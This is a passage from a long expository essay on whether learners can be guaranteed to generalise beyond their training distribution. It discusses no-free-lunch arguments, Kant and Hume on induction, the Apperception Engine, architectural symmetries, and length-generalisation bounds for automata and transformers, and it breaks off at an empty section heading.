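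Learning theory can even provide a guarantee for biases learned this way. Suppose the engineers have K candidate biases and N earlier tasks. They try every bias on every task, measure its error on held-back cases and keep the bias with the lowest average error. This is empirical risk minimisation with tasks in place of examples, so the same bound applies. On a new task, the chosen bias has an expected error at most $\sqrt{\ln K/(2N)}$ above that of the best candidate. With 20 biases and 1,000 tasks, the difference is less than four percentage points. But the bound requires the new task and the earlier ones to be independent draws from the same source, so the engineers now make the same assumption about tasks that they previously made about scans.

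### Three observations of a function on 19 values

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* examines what a learner can learn from earlier tasks without that assumption. Its example uses functions whose inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner observes that an unknown function f gives f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion (19¹⁶) functions fit these observations. They divide equally among the 19 possible values of f(0), about 15 quintillion for each.

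Most people would guess that f(0) = 0. But consider two of the functions that fit:

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19},$$

where "mod 19" means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11 and nowhere else, so the agreement set of the two functions is exactly the training data. For an input of 0, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9.

f₁ and f₂ each belong to a class of 361 functions: f₁ is a straight line of the form a₁x + a₀, and f₂ has the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. In either class, the first two observations leave only one candidate, which correctly predicts the third. f₂ is also one of 130,321 cubic polynomials, a class large enough to overfit three observations, but this is no reason to prefer f₁, because f₂ has passed the same test in a class of the same size.

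The cubic class was tailored to the data, because its leading terms come from f₂. A PAC guarantee requires the class to be fixed in advance, so it would not cover a class chosen this way. But someone could have fixed the same class before seeing any data, and the guarantee would then be as good as the one for straight lines. A general preference for low-degree polynomials is not safe either. It would do very badly on the function that is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest, which is simple in another way.

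Suppose the learner has also solved other problems of this kind, and every solution was a straight line. The paper's meta-no-free-lunch corollary concerns a sequence of N problems, each with its own function from n inputs to k outputs. The corollary generously assumes that the learner has seen the complete function for each of the first m problems. The number of ways in which the sequence could continue is then $k^{(N-m)n}$, and any given function comes next in $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of them. The share of continuations in which it comes next is therefore

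$$\frac{k^{(N-m-1)n}}{k^{(N-m)n}} = \frac{1}{k^n}.$$

To prove this, we can give each possible function its own code number. The sequence of problems is then a single function from position to code number, and the learner has seen its first m values. The count that applied to f(0) now applies to the next code number. With 19 inputs and 19 outputs there are about 2 × 10²⁴ possible functions, and each comes next in the same number of possible continuations, even if the previous thousand functions were all straight lines.

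A guarantee has to cover every continuation that its conditions allow. If the only condition is a record of past success, the next function is f₂ in some of those continuations. The count above doesn't show that a straight line is unlikely to come next. That conclusion would require treating all continuations as equally probable, which is open to the same objection as Wolpert's uniform distribution over target rules.

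### Evolution from a uniform population

Evolution may seem to avoid the need for assumptions, since the earliest organisms presumably knew very little and their descendants learn well. The same paper tests this idea with a model of an infinite population of creatures, each with genes that encode one function on the 19 values. Every day all the creatures face the same input x, and only those whose function outputs x survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

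If every function is equally common at the start, one creature in 19 survives the first day, and one in 6,859 is left after the third. All the survivors give correct answers for 4, 8 and 11. But if the input on day four is new, only one in 19 of them survives, which is no better than chance. The mathematics is the same as for a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior, with selection in place of updating.

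A small initial bias changes the outcome. Suppose 1% of the creatures carry straight lines, spread evenly over all 361, and the other 99% are uniform as before. After three days, about 16% of the survivors carry f₁, and 20.5% of the population survives a new input on day four, rising to about 80% on day five. But this depends on f₁ being the rule that decides who survives. The table shows day-four survival on a new input if the rule is f₁ or f₂, and if the initial 1% carry the special cubics instead.

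| Initial population | Survival if the rule is f₁ | Survival if the rule is f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| All functions equally common | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1% straight lines, 99% uniform | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| 1% special cubics, 99% uniform | 4.4% | 20.5% |

Selection has amplified whatever bias the population started with, and a bias that helps under one rule hurts under the other. The paper responds that real populations never started out uniform. Even in the primordial soup, molecules may have formed simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute would have been more common than others. This account of how evolution began is plausible, and the paper uses it to motivate a bias towards rules accessible to the learner. But it is also a claim about chemistry, and it helps only if simple circuits can compute the rules that matter for survival.

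Goodman's example fits the model too. If t is still in the future, an animal that expects emeralds to be grue has so far behaved exactly like one that expects them to be green, so selection cannot have favoured either for its predictions. Selection might have removed the first animal because keeping track of the date takes extra brain tissue, but that would not be evidence about the colour of future emeralds.

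Muhlstein accepts that all learning starts from an initial guess, and says that performance can be measured only as improvement on that guess. He recommends a guess that gives every describable hypothesis some probability, because a learner that rules out the truth at the start can never discover its mistake. Such a learner will eventually correct a bad guess if observations keep coming. However, he proves that no finite amount of data can remove the influence of the initial guess, because for any data already seen, some initial guess would outweigh it.

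### Local facts instead of a general principle

Some philosophers respond that Hume was wrong to look for one principle behind all inductions. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, Elliott Sober accuses Hume of reversing two quantifiers. Every induction relies on some assumption, but it does not follow that all inductions rely on the same one. Similarly, John Norton's material theory of induction holds that particular facts about an inference's subject justify the inference, so it needs no general principle of uniformity. Norton also rejects universal rules of induction, including the Bayesian one.

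The colour of emeralds is a good case for this view. It comes from traces of chromium or vanadium, and the light these absorb does not depend on when anyone first examines the stone. That fact favours "green" over "grue" without any claim about nature as a whole. Local facts can also explain why some inductions are weak. Hume remarks that nobody expects all eggs to taste the same, however alike they look. Taste depends partly on the egg's age and the hen's diet, which the shell does not show.

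The hospital has no training scans with densities above 60, so it needs facts about that range. Suppose physiologists have established that any scan with a density between the lower cut-off and 80 is normal. If the engineers build this into the classifier, it will be right about every scan between 60 and 80, whatever the mix of patients at the later hospitals. This is a guarantee for a deployment distribution that differs from the training distribution, and it depends on a fact about the target rule. Unlike the uniformity of nature, that fact is specific enough to investigate.

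The physiologists, however, examined other patients, so applying their result to new patients requires further facts about how lungs vary between populations. The engineers faced the same regress. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the local view may avoid Hume's circle but leads to this regress instead. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling, because reasoning no longer depends on one enormous assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter, and they cite doubts about whether Norton can escape the regress. They also mention Marc Lange's examples from the history of science, in which researchers made inductions with very little background theory.

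Hume thought that a chain of reasons must end in something present to the senses or memory, or else the belief has no foundation. But an observation covers only the case observed, and on his own account we go beyond it by custom. Tracing the chain back to the first organisms doesn't help, because the evolution model shows that they needed a bias as well.

In practice, people stop justifying their assumptions when they reach facts that nobody involved disputes. Where they stop matters, because some facts have survived far more tests than others. If the hospital can trace its classifier's reliability to the way X-rays pass through tissue, it relies on physics that people have tested much more thoroughly than the classifier. The guarantee still depends on the physics being the same for the next patient.

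## The Kantian view: the learner supplies the regularity

Immanuel Kant agreed with Hume that experience cannot prove that nature is regular, but he denied that people get the idea of a regular world from experience. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787), he argues that the mind imposes certain regularities on everything it experiences. If he is right, these regularities will hold in everything anyone can ever experience, however different it is from the past. This looks like a guarantee that needs no assumptions about deployment.

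### Conditions of having experience

In the *Critique*, Kant proposes assuming, as an experiment, that objects must conform to the way people know them (Bxvi; A and B refer to pages in the first and second editions). Philosophers had previously assumed that knowledge must conform to its objects.

The hospital's scanner is a rough analogy. If it can produce only greyscale images of a fixed size, the staff know in advance that the next scan will be a greyscale image of that size, whoever the patient is. They know this from the scanner, not from earlier patients. Kant thinks human experience also has fixed forms, although nobody can replace them as a hospital can replace a scanner.

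Space and time are two of these forms. At A23/B38, Kant argues that nobody could learn about space by noticing that things lie next to each other, because noticing this already requires representing them in space. Experience also depends on the categories, twelve basic concepts that include substance and cause.

Evans (2022), in *The Apperception Engine*, treats the *Critique* as a design for a learning system and explains why such a system needs more than sensation. A robot's camera may show a yellow pixel to the left of a red one without showing which object is in front. If the camera sweeps across a house, the images don't show whether the house is changing or only the view. The robot has to work out where and when things are by connecting its sensations according to rules. In Kant's theory, the categories supply the most general of these rules.

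Kant concludes at A158/B197 that the conditions for having experience are also conditions on the objects of experience. Anything that failed to meet them could never appear to anyone as an object or event, so nobody could come across a counterexample. The conclusion covers only things as they appear to people, and Kant held that nobody can know what things are like apart from how they appear.

### The argument about causes

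Hume's account of custom takes for granted that people can see one event follow another. In the Second Analogy, a part of the *Critique* that begins at A189/B232, Kant replies that this already depends on the concept of cause. His examples are a house and a ship drifting downstream. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People perceive things one after another. They look at the roof of a house and then at its foundation, or see the ship upstream and then downstream.
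2. The order of the perceptions therefore does not show whether anything happened. The roof and the foundation exist at the same time, whereas the ship really moves.
3. Nobody can settle the matter by checking when each state occurred, because time itself is not something that anyone can perceive.
4. What distinguishes the ship is that the order is fixed. An observer could have started with the foundation of the house, but could not have seen the ship downstream first.
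5. The order can be fixed only if a rule makes the later state follow from something that came before it. That earlier thing is its cause.
6. So anyone who experiences an event must treat it as having a cause, and nobody could experience an uncaused event as an event at all.

P. F. Strawson, in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), called the central step "a non sequitur of numbing grossness". If the ship moved downstream and the observer watched it, the observer had to see it upstream first, but it does not follow that the ship had to move downstream.

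Kant's interpreters also disagree about how much he claims. On Evans's reading, an observer can see a clean jumper become dirty only if they have already formed some causal judgement, for example that wallowing in mud makes clothes dirty. Béatrice Longuenesse, whom Evans cites, thinks the observer needs only to be committed to looking for a causal rule. Her reading fits ordinary life better, since doctors often observe a disease long before anyone knows its cause. But it also makes the principle less useful for prediction, because an observer can look for a rule and never find one.

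### What the principle leaves to experience

Even if the argument works, it shows only that every event has some cause. Kant illustrates this limit with wax at A766/B794. If hard wax melts, he can know without further observation that something came before, such as the sun's warmth, from which the melting followed by a constant law. But only experience can teach him that warmth melts wax. He argues that Hume saw that people can't know particular laws in advance, and wrongly inferred that the causal principle itself is uncertain. At B165, Kant says more generally that the particular laws of nature all fall under the categories but cannot be fully derived from them.

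The hospital's target rule is empirical. Kant's principle implies that every shadow on a scan has a cause, but it does not determine the density at which a scan becomes abnormal.

Nine years after the first edition, Kant raised a more serious possibility in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), known as the third *Critique*. In section V of the published introduction, he grants that nature could follow the causal principle everywhere and still have particular laws so varied that people could never find an order they could grasp (Academy edition, vol. 5, p. 185). In an earlier introduction, which he left unpublished, he describes the same possibility as a chaotic aggregate of laws with no trace of a system (vol. 20, p. 209).

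Kant responds that inquirers must proceed as if the particular laws form a system they can understand, with narrow laws falling under broader ones. Otherwise they would have no reason to compare observations or look for general laws. For Kant, the power of judgement gives this principle to itself and does not prescribe it to nature. In learning theory terms, the principle is an inductive bias towards systematic hypotheses. It guides the search for laws but does not guarantee success, and Kant did not claim to have proved that nature satisfies it.

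### A lamp with a hidden counter

Suppose a lamp is on at odd seconds and off at even seconds until a set date, after which a hidden counter keeps it on permanently. Everything the lamp does has a cause, and people have no trouble experiencing it. But a learner trained before the date will predict that the lamp keeps alternating. After the date, the learner will be wrong at every even second, so it will do no better than guessing at random.

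The counter answers a possible Kantian objection, that no real law mentions a date because time itself causes nothing. The rule "when the counter reaches its limit, the lamp stays on" mentions no date and holds at all times, but the counter doesn't reach its limit until the set date. A second lamp with no counter would behave the same way until then. Both lamps are consistent with the training data and with the principle that every event has a cause. As with "green" and "grue", the learner needs some other reason to choose between them.

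Kant thought that experience requires a good deal of regularity. At A100–101, he says that if cinnabar were sometimes red and sometimes black, sometimes light and sometimes heavy, nobody would come to associate its colour with its weight. But a single change after years of steady behaviour is far less irregular than that.

The lamp example is an objection to using Kant's principle as a guarantee of out-of-distribution generalisation. To guarantee the lamp's later behaviour, one would have to assume something about the target rule, such as that there is no counter. The example does not count against Kant's own claims, since he never said that anyone could know particular laws in advance.

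### The Apperception Engine

A Kantian might hope that stricter conditions on a learner's theories would do better than the causal principle alone. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that imposes such conditions, called the Apperception Engine after a term Kant used for the joining of perceptions into a single consciousness.

The program takes a sequence of sensor readings, some of which may be missing, and searches for a theory that reproduces them. A theory specifies some objects, their possible properties and relations, their initial state, rules for how one state leads to the next, and constraints on which properties exclude each other. Running the rules from the initial state fills in the missing readings and predicts future ones.

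An acceptable theory must also meet four unity conditions:

- Spatial unity requires a chain of relations between any two objects at every time step.
- Conceptual unity requires every property and relation to appear in some constraint, such as the constraint that a lamp is either on or off and never both.
- Static unity requires every state to satisfy all the constraints, along with any rules about what must be true at the same moment.
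- Temporal unity requires causal rules to connect each state to the next, and these rules must apply to all objects at all times.

Many theories can meet these conditions for the same readings, so the program looks for the shortest. A theory's length is the number of facts in its initial state plus the number of conditions and conclusions in its rules. In one example, two sensors switch on and off in a pattern that repeats every three steps. A theory that gives each sensor three hidden states has a length of 16. The program instead selects a theory of length 12, in which the on and off states pass around a ring of three sensors, one of them unobserved.

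In *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) tested the program on five kinds of task. They counted an answer as correct only if every hidden reading was right. For three of the tasks, they compared the program with two small neural networks and two trivial methods, one that always predicts the same value and one that repeats the previous reading.

| Task | Number of tasks | Apperception Engine | Best neural network | Best trivial method |
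|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule | 256 | 97.3% | 15.5% | 29.2% |
| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73.3% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Letter sequences of the kind used in intelligence tests | 30 | 76.7% | 18.7% | 33.3% |
| Combining light and touch sensors | 20 | 85.0% | not given | not given |
| Locating moving objects hidden behind others | 20 | 90.0% | not given | not given |

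The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Each network could train only on the one short sequence it had to complete, and Evans and colleagues say this explains the networks' weak results. The program also worked from a single sequence, but it was given background facts too, such as the order of the alphabet and of the musical notes.

The failures matter more for guarantees. In seven of the 256 cell tasks and three of the letter sequences, the program found a theory that met all four conditions but predicted wrongly. In the other letter failures and all eight music failures, it found no acceptable theory within its time and memory limits.

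The tests also assume that the hidden readings come from the same sequence as the visible ones, and that a fixed rule without noise produces both. Evans and colleagues reason that such a sequence has a simplest explanation, which they treat as the correct one. Some of the letter sequences come from a test designed by José Hernández-Orallo, who kept a sequence only if every program that generates it and is almost as short as the shortest one continues it the same way. This is a sensible way to make a puzzle fair because it ensures that the simple continuation is the right one, but the lamp's maker gave no such assurance about its readings.

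### Two theories of seven readings

Evans and colleagues prove that every finite sequence of readings has at least one theory that meets the unity conditions. Their proof gives each object a separate hidden state for every time step. They illustrate it with seven readings from a single sensor, which could be the lamp. The readings alternate between on and off, ending with on.

The theory in the proof has seven hidden states. Each leads to the next, but nothing follows the seventh, and in this program's language a fact remains true until something incompatible replaces it. The lamp therefore stays in the seventh state and remains on forever. A much smaller theory has just two causal rules: if the lamp is on, it will next be off, and if it is off, it will next be on. With one extra object and relation to satisfy spatial unity, the costs and predictions are as follows:

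| Theory | Cost | Readings 1 to 7 | Reading 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules | 6 | all correct | off |
| Seven hidden states | 28 | all correct | on |

Both theories meet all four unity conditions, so the conditions do not determine the eighth reading. The program would reject the seven-state theory because it is more complex, which would be a mistake if the lamp contained a counter that took effect at the seventh second.

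The theorem also implies that the unity conditions alone cannot provide even a PAC guarantee. Each theory can be treated as a rule that gives the lamp's state at each second. Since every sequence of readings has an acceptable theory, these rules can produce every possible labelling of the first n seconds, for any n, so their class has infinite VC dimension. Limiting the size of a theory makes the class finite, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption that the world has a theory that small.

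### Is an inductive bias a Kantian a priori?

Evans says that Kant's unity conditions give the program a "strong inductive bias" that lets it learn from very little data. An inductive bias is naturally compared to Kant's a priori, because both precede the data and make learning from them possible. The regress of learned biases also suggests that no learner can get all its biases from data.

For Kant, however, "a priori" also means necessary. In *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* (1920), Hans Reichenbach separated two meanings of the term. An a priori principle could be one that is true for all time or one that helps define what a theory counts as an object. Reichenbach kept the second meaning and gave up the first because Einstein had replaced the Euclidean geometry that Kant considered necessary.

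An inductive bias can be a priori only in the second sense. The hospital's engineers can choose the class of intervals or the class with labels reversed above a density of 60, just as they can choose whether to build a symmetry into a network. They choose before seeing the data, and either choice can be wrong about the next patient.

Laiho and Arstila (2026), in *More than roots*, make a similar point about predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Swanson (2016) had compared the theory's very abstract expectations, called hyperpriors, to Kant's space and time. Laiho and Arstila reply that hyperpriors come from experience and remain open to revision, whereas Kant's forms are necessary for having any experience. They still call predictive processing a contemporary variant of Kantianism, because both theories describe a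 layered mind that constructs its experience and has no direct access to the world. Even if the theories do share this view of how a mind is organised, that gives no reason to think the mind's expectations are true.

Experiments on the Apperception Engine also bear on whether its conditions are necessary. When Evans and colleagues removed the requirement of spatial unity, accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7% on the rows of cells and from 76.7% to 73.3% on the letter sequences. The score on music did not change, because the background facts already satisfied the requirement. Evans could reply that a system without spatial unity has no experience in Kant's sense, however well it predicts, but he would then have to accept that a condition of experience need not be a condition of good prediction.

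Removing conceptual unity reduced accuracy to between 0% and 7% on the same three tasks. This drop is less impressive than it sounds, because without constraints no fact is incompatible with any other. In this program's language, that means a fact stays true once it becomes true.

### Lorenz's biological reading

In *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), the zoologist Konrad Lorenz tries to explain why the mind's basic forms of thought fit the world. He argues that people inherit these forms much as they inherit their organs. A fish's fins suit the water before the fish hatches, because its ancestors evolved there. The forms of thought are likewise a priori for the individual, but the species acquired them through long contact with its surroundings.

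This account explains the fit without making the world of experience depend on the mind, but it gives up necessity. Selection favours whatever worked well enough for an organism's ancestors, and Lorenz accepted that no human form of thought is absolutely valid. Possible examples of these limits come from parts of physics that human ancestors never had to deal with. General relativity describes space and time as curved, and on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics nothing determines exactly when a radioactive atom decays.

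Kant had already considered a similar idea at B167–168, with a creator in place of evolution. Our maker might have implanted the categories in us so that they would agree with the laws of nature. Kant objects that we could then say only that we are unable to think of cause and effect in any other way, not that the effect really follows from the cause, which is just what a sceptic would most want.

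The objection applies equally to Lorenz. Inherited expectations can be far more specific than Kant's categories, and so more useful for prediction, but they are reliable only where the new environment resembles the one in which they evolved in the relevant ways.

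## Can architecture supply the guarantee?

Evolution gave animals their expectations, but engineers can choose which ones to build into a learner. A neural network's architecture is the form of its computation, such as the number of layers and which units share weights, and it stays fixed while training changes the weights. If an architecture forces some property on every rule the network can learn, that property holds for all inputs, including those unlike any training example.

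### Symmetry

Suppose technicians at a later hospital sometimes load scans sideways. The engineers can prepare for this without any sideways training scans. They take a network h that turns a square scan into a score, run it on the scan in all four orientations and average the scores:

$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[h(x) + h(Rx) + h(R^2x) + h(R^3x)\big],$$

where R turns the scan by 90 degrees. Four quarter turns restore the original, so turning the scan first only changes the order of the four terms. Therefore g(Rx) = g(x) for every scan and every setting of the weights.

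The target rule f determines whether that shared output is correct. Turning a scan doesn't change its correct label, so f(Rx) = f(x), and the classifier is wrong about a turned scan exactly when it is wrong about the original. If Q consists of the scans from P turned sideways, then R_Q(g) = R_P(g), and any PAC guarantee for the training distribution P also covers the deployment distribution Q.

Handwritten digits lack this symmetry, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Suppose 6s and 9s each make up 10% of the images, and the 9s look exactly like upside-down 6s. A rotation-invariant network gives both the same label, so it gets at least 10% of all images wrong, however much data it trains on.

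Unlike turning a chest scan, mirroring it makes a normal scan look like one from a patient whose heart is on the right, which is a rare abnormality. If the classifier is supposed to report that abnormality, its architecture must not be invariant to mirroring, so the engineers need to know some anatomy to choose the right symmetry.

Many standard architectures contain symmetries, and *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) lists several. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so when an object moves, the network's response moves with it. Soft attention, the central operation of transformers, treats its inputs as an unordered collection unless engineers add information about position. Engineers can also train on transformed copies of the data, which encourages a symmetry but does not enforce it.

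### Straight lines

An architecture limited to straight lines would suit the scanner calibration problem, where two noise-free measurements determine the output at every density. With noise, the result is weaker. Suppose the engineers take 11 readings at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, each with an independent random error of standard deviation 1, and fit a line by least squares. The standard error of the fitted line, which is the typical size of its error at x, is

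$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{11} + \frac{(x-5)^2}{110}}.$$

Here 5 is the average position of the readings, and 110 is the sum of their squared distances from it.

| Position x | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 94.9 |

The fitted slope is typically off by about 0.1, which hardly matters near the readings, but the standard error grows without limit as inputs get farther away, so no single error level covers every deployment input. The engineers can work out how many readings they need if they know the highest density that later hospitals will see, but that maximum is a fact about Q.

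The location of the readings also matters. Reducing the standard error at x = 100 to 0.3 would require repeating the whole set about 900 times, while a single reading taken at x = 100 would already have a standard error of 1.

All these figures assume that the true relation is a straight line. Most neural networks can also fit curves. In a common design, each unit applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The network's output is then made up of finitely many linear pieces, so along any straight path away from the data it eventually stays on one piece and becomes exactly linear. Xu and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that simple networks of this kind become close to linear a short distance outside the training range.

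Suppose such a network has learned x² accurately between 0 and 10, and beyond 10 it continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point. At x = 100 it outputs 1,900, but the correct value is 10,000. Xu and colleagues also proved that these networks can extrapolate correctly when the target is linear and the training data are varied enough. Knowing the architecture therefore lets us partly predict how a network will extrapolate, but whether the extrapolation is correct depends on the target rule.

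### Reusable parts and new combinations

Goyal and Bengio argue that larger datasets and more computing power will not be enough for strong out-of-distribution generalisation. They propose further inductive biases, modelled on conscious human thought:

- The learner represents the world through high-level variables that have causal roles, such as objects and their properties.
- A change in distribution comes from a causal intervention that affects only a few of these variables.
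- Knowledge consists of reusable pieces that apply to many different objects, and each piece depends on only a few variables.
- Reasoning uses short causal chains, even between events far apart in time.
- Goals and context influence how the learner processes its sensory input.

For example, a new scanner may change the contrast of the images without changing how a disease damages tissue. A network with separate parts for image contrast and tissue damage could adjust the first part and keep the second. Goyal and Bengio similarly distinguish Einstein's equation relating mass and energy, which they expect to hold whatever else changes, from an equation describing a country's economy as growing by 5% a year, which holds only while that growth rate lasts.

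These proposals are plausible, but most of them are claims about the world as well as network designs. If a later hospital has a different scanner, different diseases and different ways of positioning patients, more than a few variables change. Goyal and Bengio accept that, without the i.i.d. assumption, we can conclude nothing about a new distribution unless other assumptions connect it to the old one. They also say that how to combine the inductive biases they propose efficiently in a single system is still largely an open question.

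Architectures with reusable parts are meant to handle new combinations of things the learner has met separately. Suppose one drug lowers blood pressure by 10 units and another lowers it by 5. If their effects add, taking both lowers it by 15, and a network that can only add effects will predict this from data on each drug alone. But some drugs interact, and then the same network will be wrong about the combination however well it has learned the effect of each drug.

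In *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "generative effect" to mean something new that emerges when two concepts combine, and they prove a no-free-lunch theorem for combinations. Each example has two factors, such as an object's shape and size, and the learner sees only some of the possible pairs. A composition rule describes how examples of one pair correspond to examples of another. Fu and colleagues add up each learner's chances of finding the right rule over all possible rules. This total is the same for any two learners that choose from equally many functions, provided that both perfectly fit the pairs they have seen and some further conditions hold.

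Like Wolpert's average over target rules, this total gives every possibility equal weight, so it doesn't show that all learners do equally well on the combinations that occur in practice. The definition of a composition rule is also very broad. It doesn't require the change from round to square to work the same way for large and small objects, which is the kind of regularity that makes composition useful. The theorem does show that describing inputs as combinations of familiar parts gives no advantage without an assumption about how the parts combine.

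### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

Length generalisation is success on inputs longer than any in the training data. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, note that language-processing systems often need it because long sequences are rare and take a lot of compute to train on. They study an idealised learner that receives the correct yes-or-no label for every string of symbols up to some length. The learner returns the simplest rule that fits these labels, and it succeeds only if the rule labels strings of every length correctly.

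Let H_c be the set of rules with complexity at most c, for some chosen measure of complexity. The training length the learner needs is

$$N(c) = \min\{n : \text{any two different rules in } H_c \text{ differ on some string of length at most } n\}.$$

In the worst case, no learner can identify the target rule from shorter strings. If two different rules give the same answers up to the training length, the learner receives the same data whichever rule is the target, so it must be wrong about one of them.

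This length is small for finite automata. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed set of states, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. Two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Chen and colleagues prove that strings up to length 2q − 2 are enough to identify any automaton with at most q states. For q = 10, the length is 18, and there are 524,287 binary strings of that length or shorter, including the empty string.

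This number comes from considering two such automata side by side, with at most 2q states in total. Two states belong to the same group if they give the same answers on all strings up to length n. At n = 0 there are at most two groups, the accepting and non-accepting states. Each time n increases by one, either some group splits or the grouping never changes again. There can't be more than 2q groups, so the splitting stops by n = 2q − 2. If the two starting states are still in the same group at that point, the automata agree on every string.

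After training on strings of up to 18 symbols, the learner is therefore right about strings of a million symbols, whatever the deployment distribution. But this depends on the limit of 10 states. Suppose the true rule accepts strings with at least nineteen 1s, which takes 20 states. Every string of up to 18 symbols then has the label "no", and the simplest rule that fits is a one-state automaton that rejects everything.

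For some classes, nobody can compute how long the training strings must be. A context-free grammar generates strings by repeatedly replacing symbols with other symbols. A linear grammar is a context-free grammar in which each replacement contains at most one symbol that can be replaced again. For any given complexity there are only finitely many grammars to tell apart, so some finite length is enough. But Chen and colleagues prove that no computable function of the complexity is an upper bound on this length. If one existed, a computer could decide whether any two linear grammars generate the same strings by comparing them on all strings up to the bound, and no program can decide this in general.

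### Transformers and counting programs

Transformers are the architecture behind large language models. They process a sequence in layers, and in each layer attention gives every position a weighted average of information from the sequence so far. Theorists often study them through C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how often conditions have held and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether a string contains more a's than b's.

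Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that an idealised training procedure generalises to longer inputs for certain targets, once the training inputs are long enough. For each n, the procedure picks a transformer that matches the target on all inputs up to length n/2 while keeping several measures of complexity as low as possible. One of these penalises attention between distant positions that depends only on where the positions are. If the target belongs to a certain class, which includes all those that C-RASP programs can express, then the chosen transformer is correct up to length n for all large enough n. The theorem doesn't give a value for how large n must be, so an engineer who has trained on strings of length 1,000 cannot use it to tell whether that is long enough.

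Chen and colleagues found explicit bounds on the training length needed for restricted versions of C-RASP. Their one-layer programs compare the number of 1s in a string with its length, using whole-number constants of size at most T. Training strings of length proportional to T² are enough for these programs. Their two-layer programs combine K such comparisons, and the length needed is at most T raised to a power proportional to K.

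The full language has no such bound. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that with two or more layers, no computable function of a program's size limits how long the training strings must be. The same is true of transformers that round numbers outside attention but keep exact averages within it. (The lead author is Andy Yang, and Chenxiao Yang led the work on domain hierarchies.)

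The proof uses equations whose unknowns are whole numbers. No program can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. For each equation, Andy Yang and colleagues construct a two-layer C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different symbols form a solution. To encode 3 × 2 = 6, for example, the string contains three x's followed by two blocks, each with three z's and one y, and some extra symbols that help with the counting. The program checks that every block has as many z's as there are x's. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string.

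A learner that has seen only rejected strings cannot distinguish this program from one that rejects everything. The shortest string on which the two programs differ encodes a solution, and it can be very long even for a short equation. For example, the smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 in positive whole numbers has x = 1,766,319,049, so a string that encodes it in this way needs more than three quintillion symbols for x² alone.

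Real computers also round numbers within attention. For transformers that do this, Andy Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the required training length that grows exponentially with the transformer's size, and show that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 2^p a's. With p = 30, it rejects every string with fewer than about 1.07 billion a's, so training on shorter strings cannot distinguish it from a transformer that rejects everything.

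Chenxiao Yang and colleagues also describe exponential bounds by Izzo and colleagues (2026) for a version of the two-layer transformer in which parts of the computation can change only gradually as their inputs change. According to Yang and colleagues, the bounds apply to approximate agreement on longer inputs instead of exact identification. The bounds don't conflict with the uncomputability theorem, because C-RASP programs appear to need sharper changes than these transformers allow.

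These bounds all describe the hardest cases among programs of a given size, so many tasks may need much shorter strings. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account of which tasks are hard. They study two restricted forms of C-RASP, both with exponential length bounds. One of these forms matches transformers that round everywhere. Training on every string up to an exponential length would take a doubly exponential number of examples. They prove that an exponential number is enough if the examples are strings with short compressed descriptions, such as "a million a's, then one b", though some of these strings are still extremely long.

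The result suggests why transformers find some counting tasks harder than others. A program that checks for more than k a's only needs to store the number k, so its size grows with the number of digits in k, and the bound on the number of training examples is polynomial in k. A program that checks for an even number of a's, up to a maximum of k, has to list every allowed even number, so its size grows with k and the bound is exponential in k.

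### Failures of trained transformers

In experiments by Zetzsche and colleagues, transformers generalised almost perfectly to longer strings when checking for more than k a's, but failed on the capped even-number task at moderate values of k, with failures reported for k as low as 50. This fits the theory, but the exponential figure is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the even-number task needs that many examples.

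Models have a similar problem with arithmetic. Andy Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Nogueira and colleagues (2021) in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights trained on 15-digit addition but could not add 20-digit numbers. In the same line of work, models trained on 30 digits could succeed on 60, but beyond a certain point more training data made little difference.

In other experiments, transformers have generalised from length 50 to length 150, or from 40 to 500. Andy Yang and colleagues say that performance always declines at long enough lengths, even when the transformer has enough layers and precision to express the correct rule. They conclude that the failures must come from how the transformers learn. So even if an architecture can express the right rule, training still has to select it from among the others that fit the training data.

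These experiments mostly used transformers trained from scratch on a single task. Chen and colleagues note that for some tasks, changing the input format or letting the model write out intermediate steps makes length generalisation possible. The results therefore don't measure how well a current language model would do if it could write out intermediate steps or run a calculator.

### An order that defeats every learner

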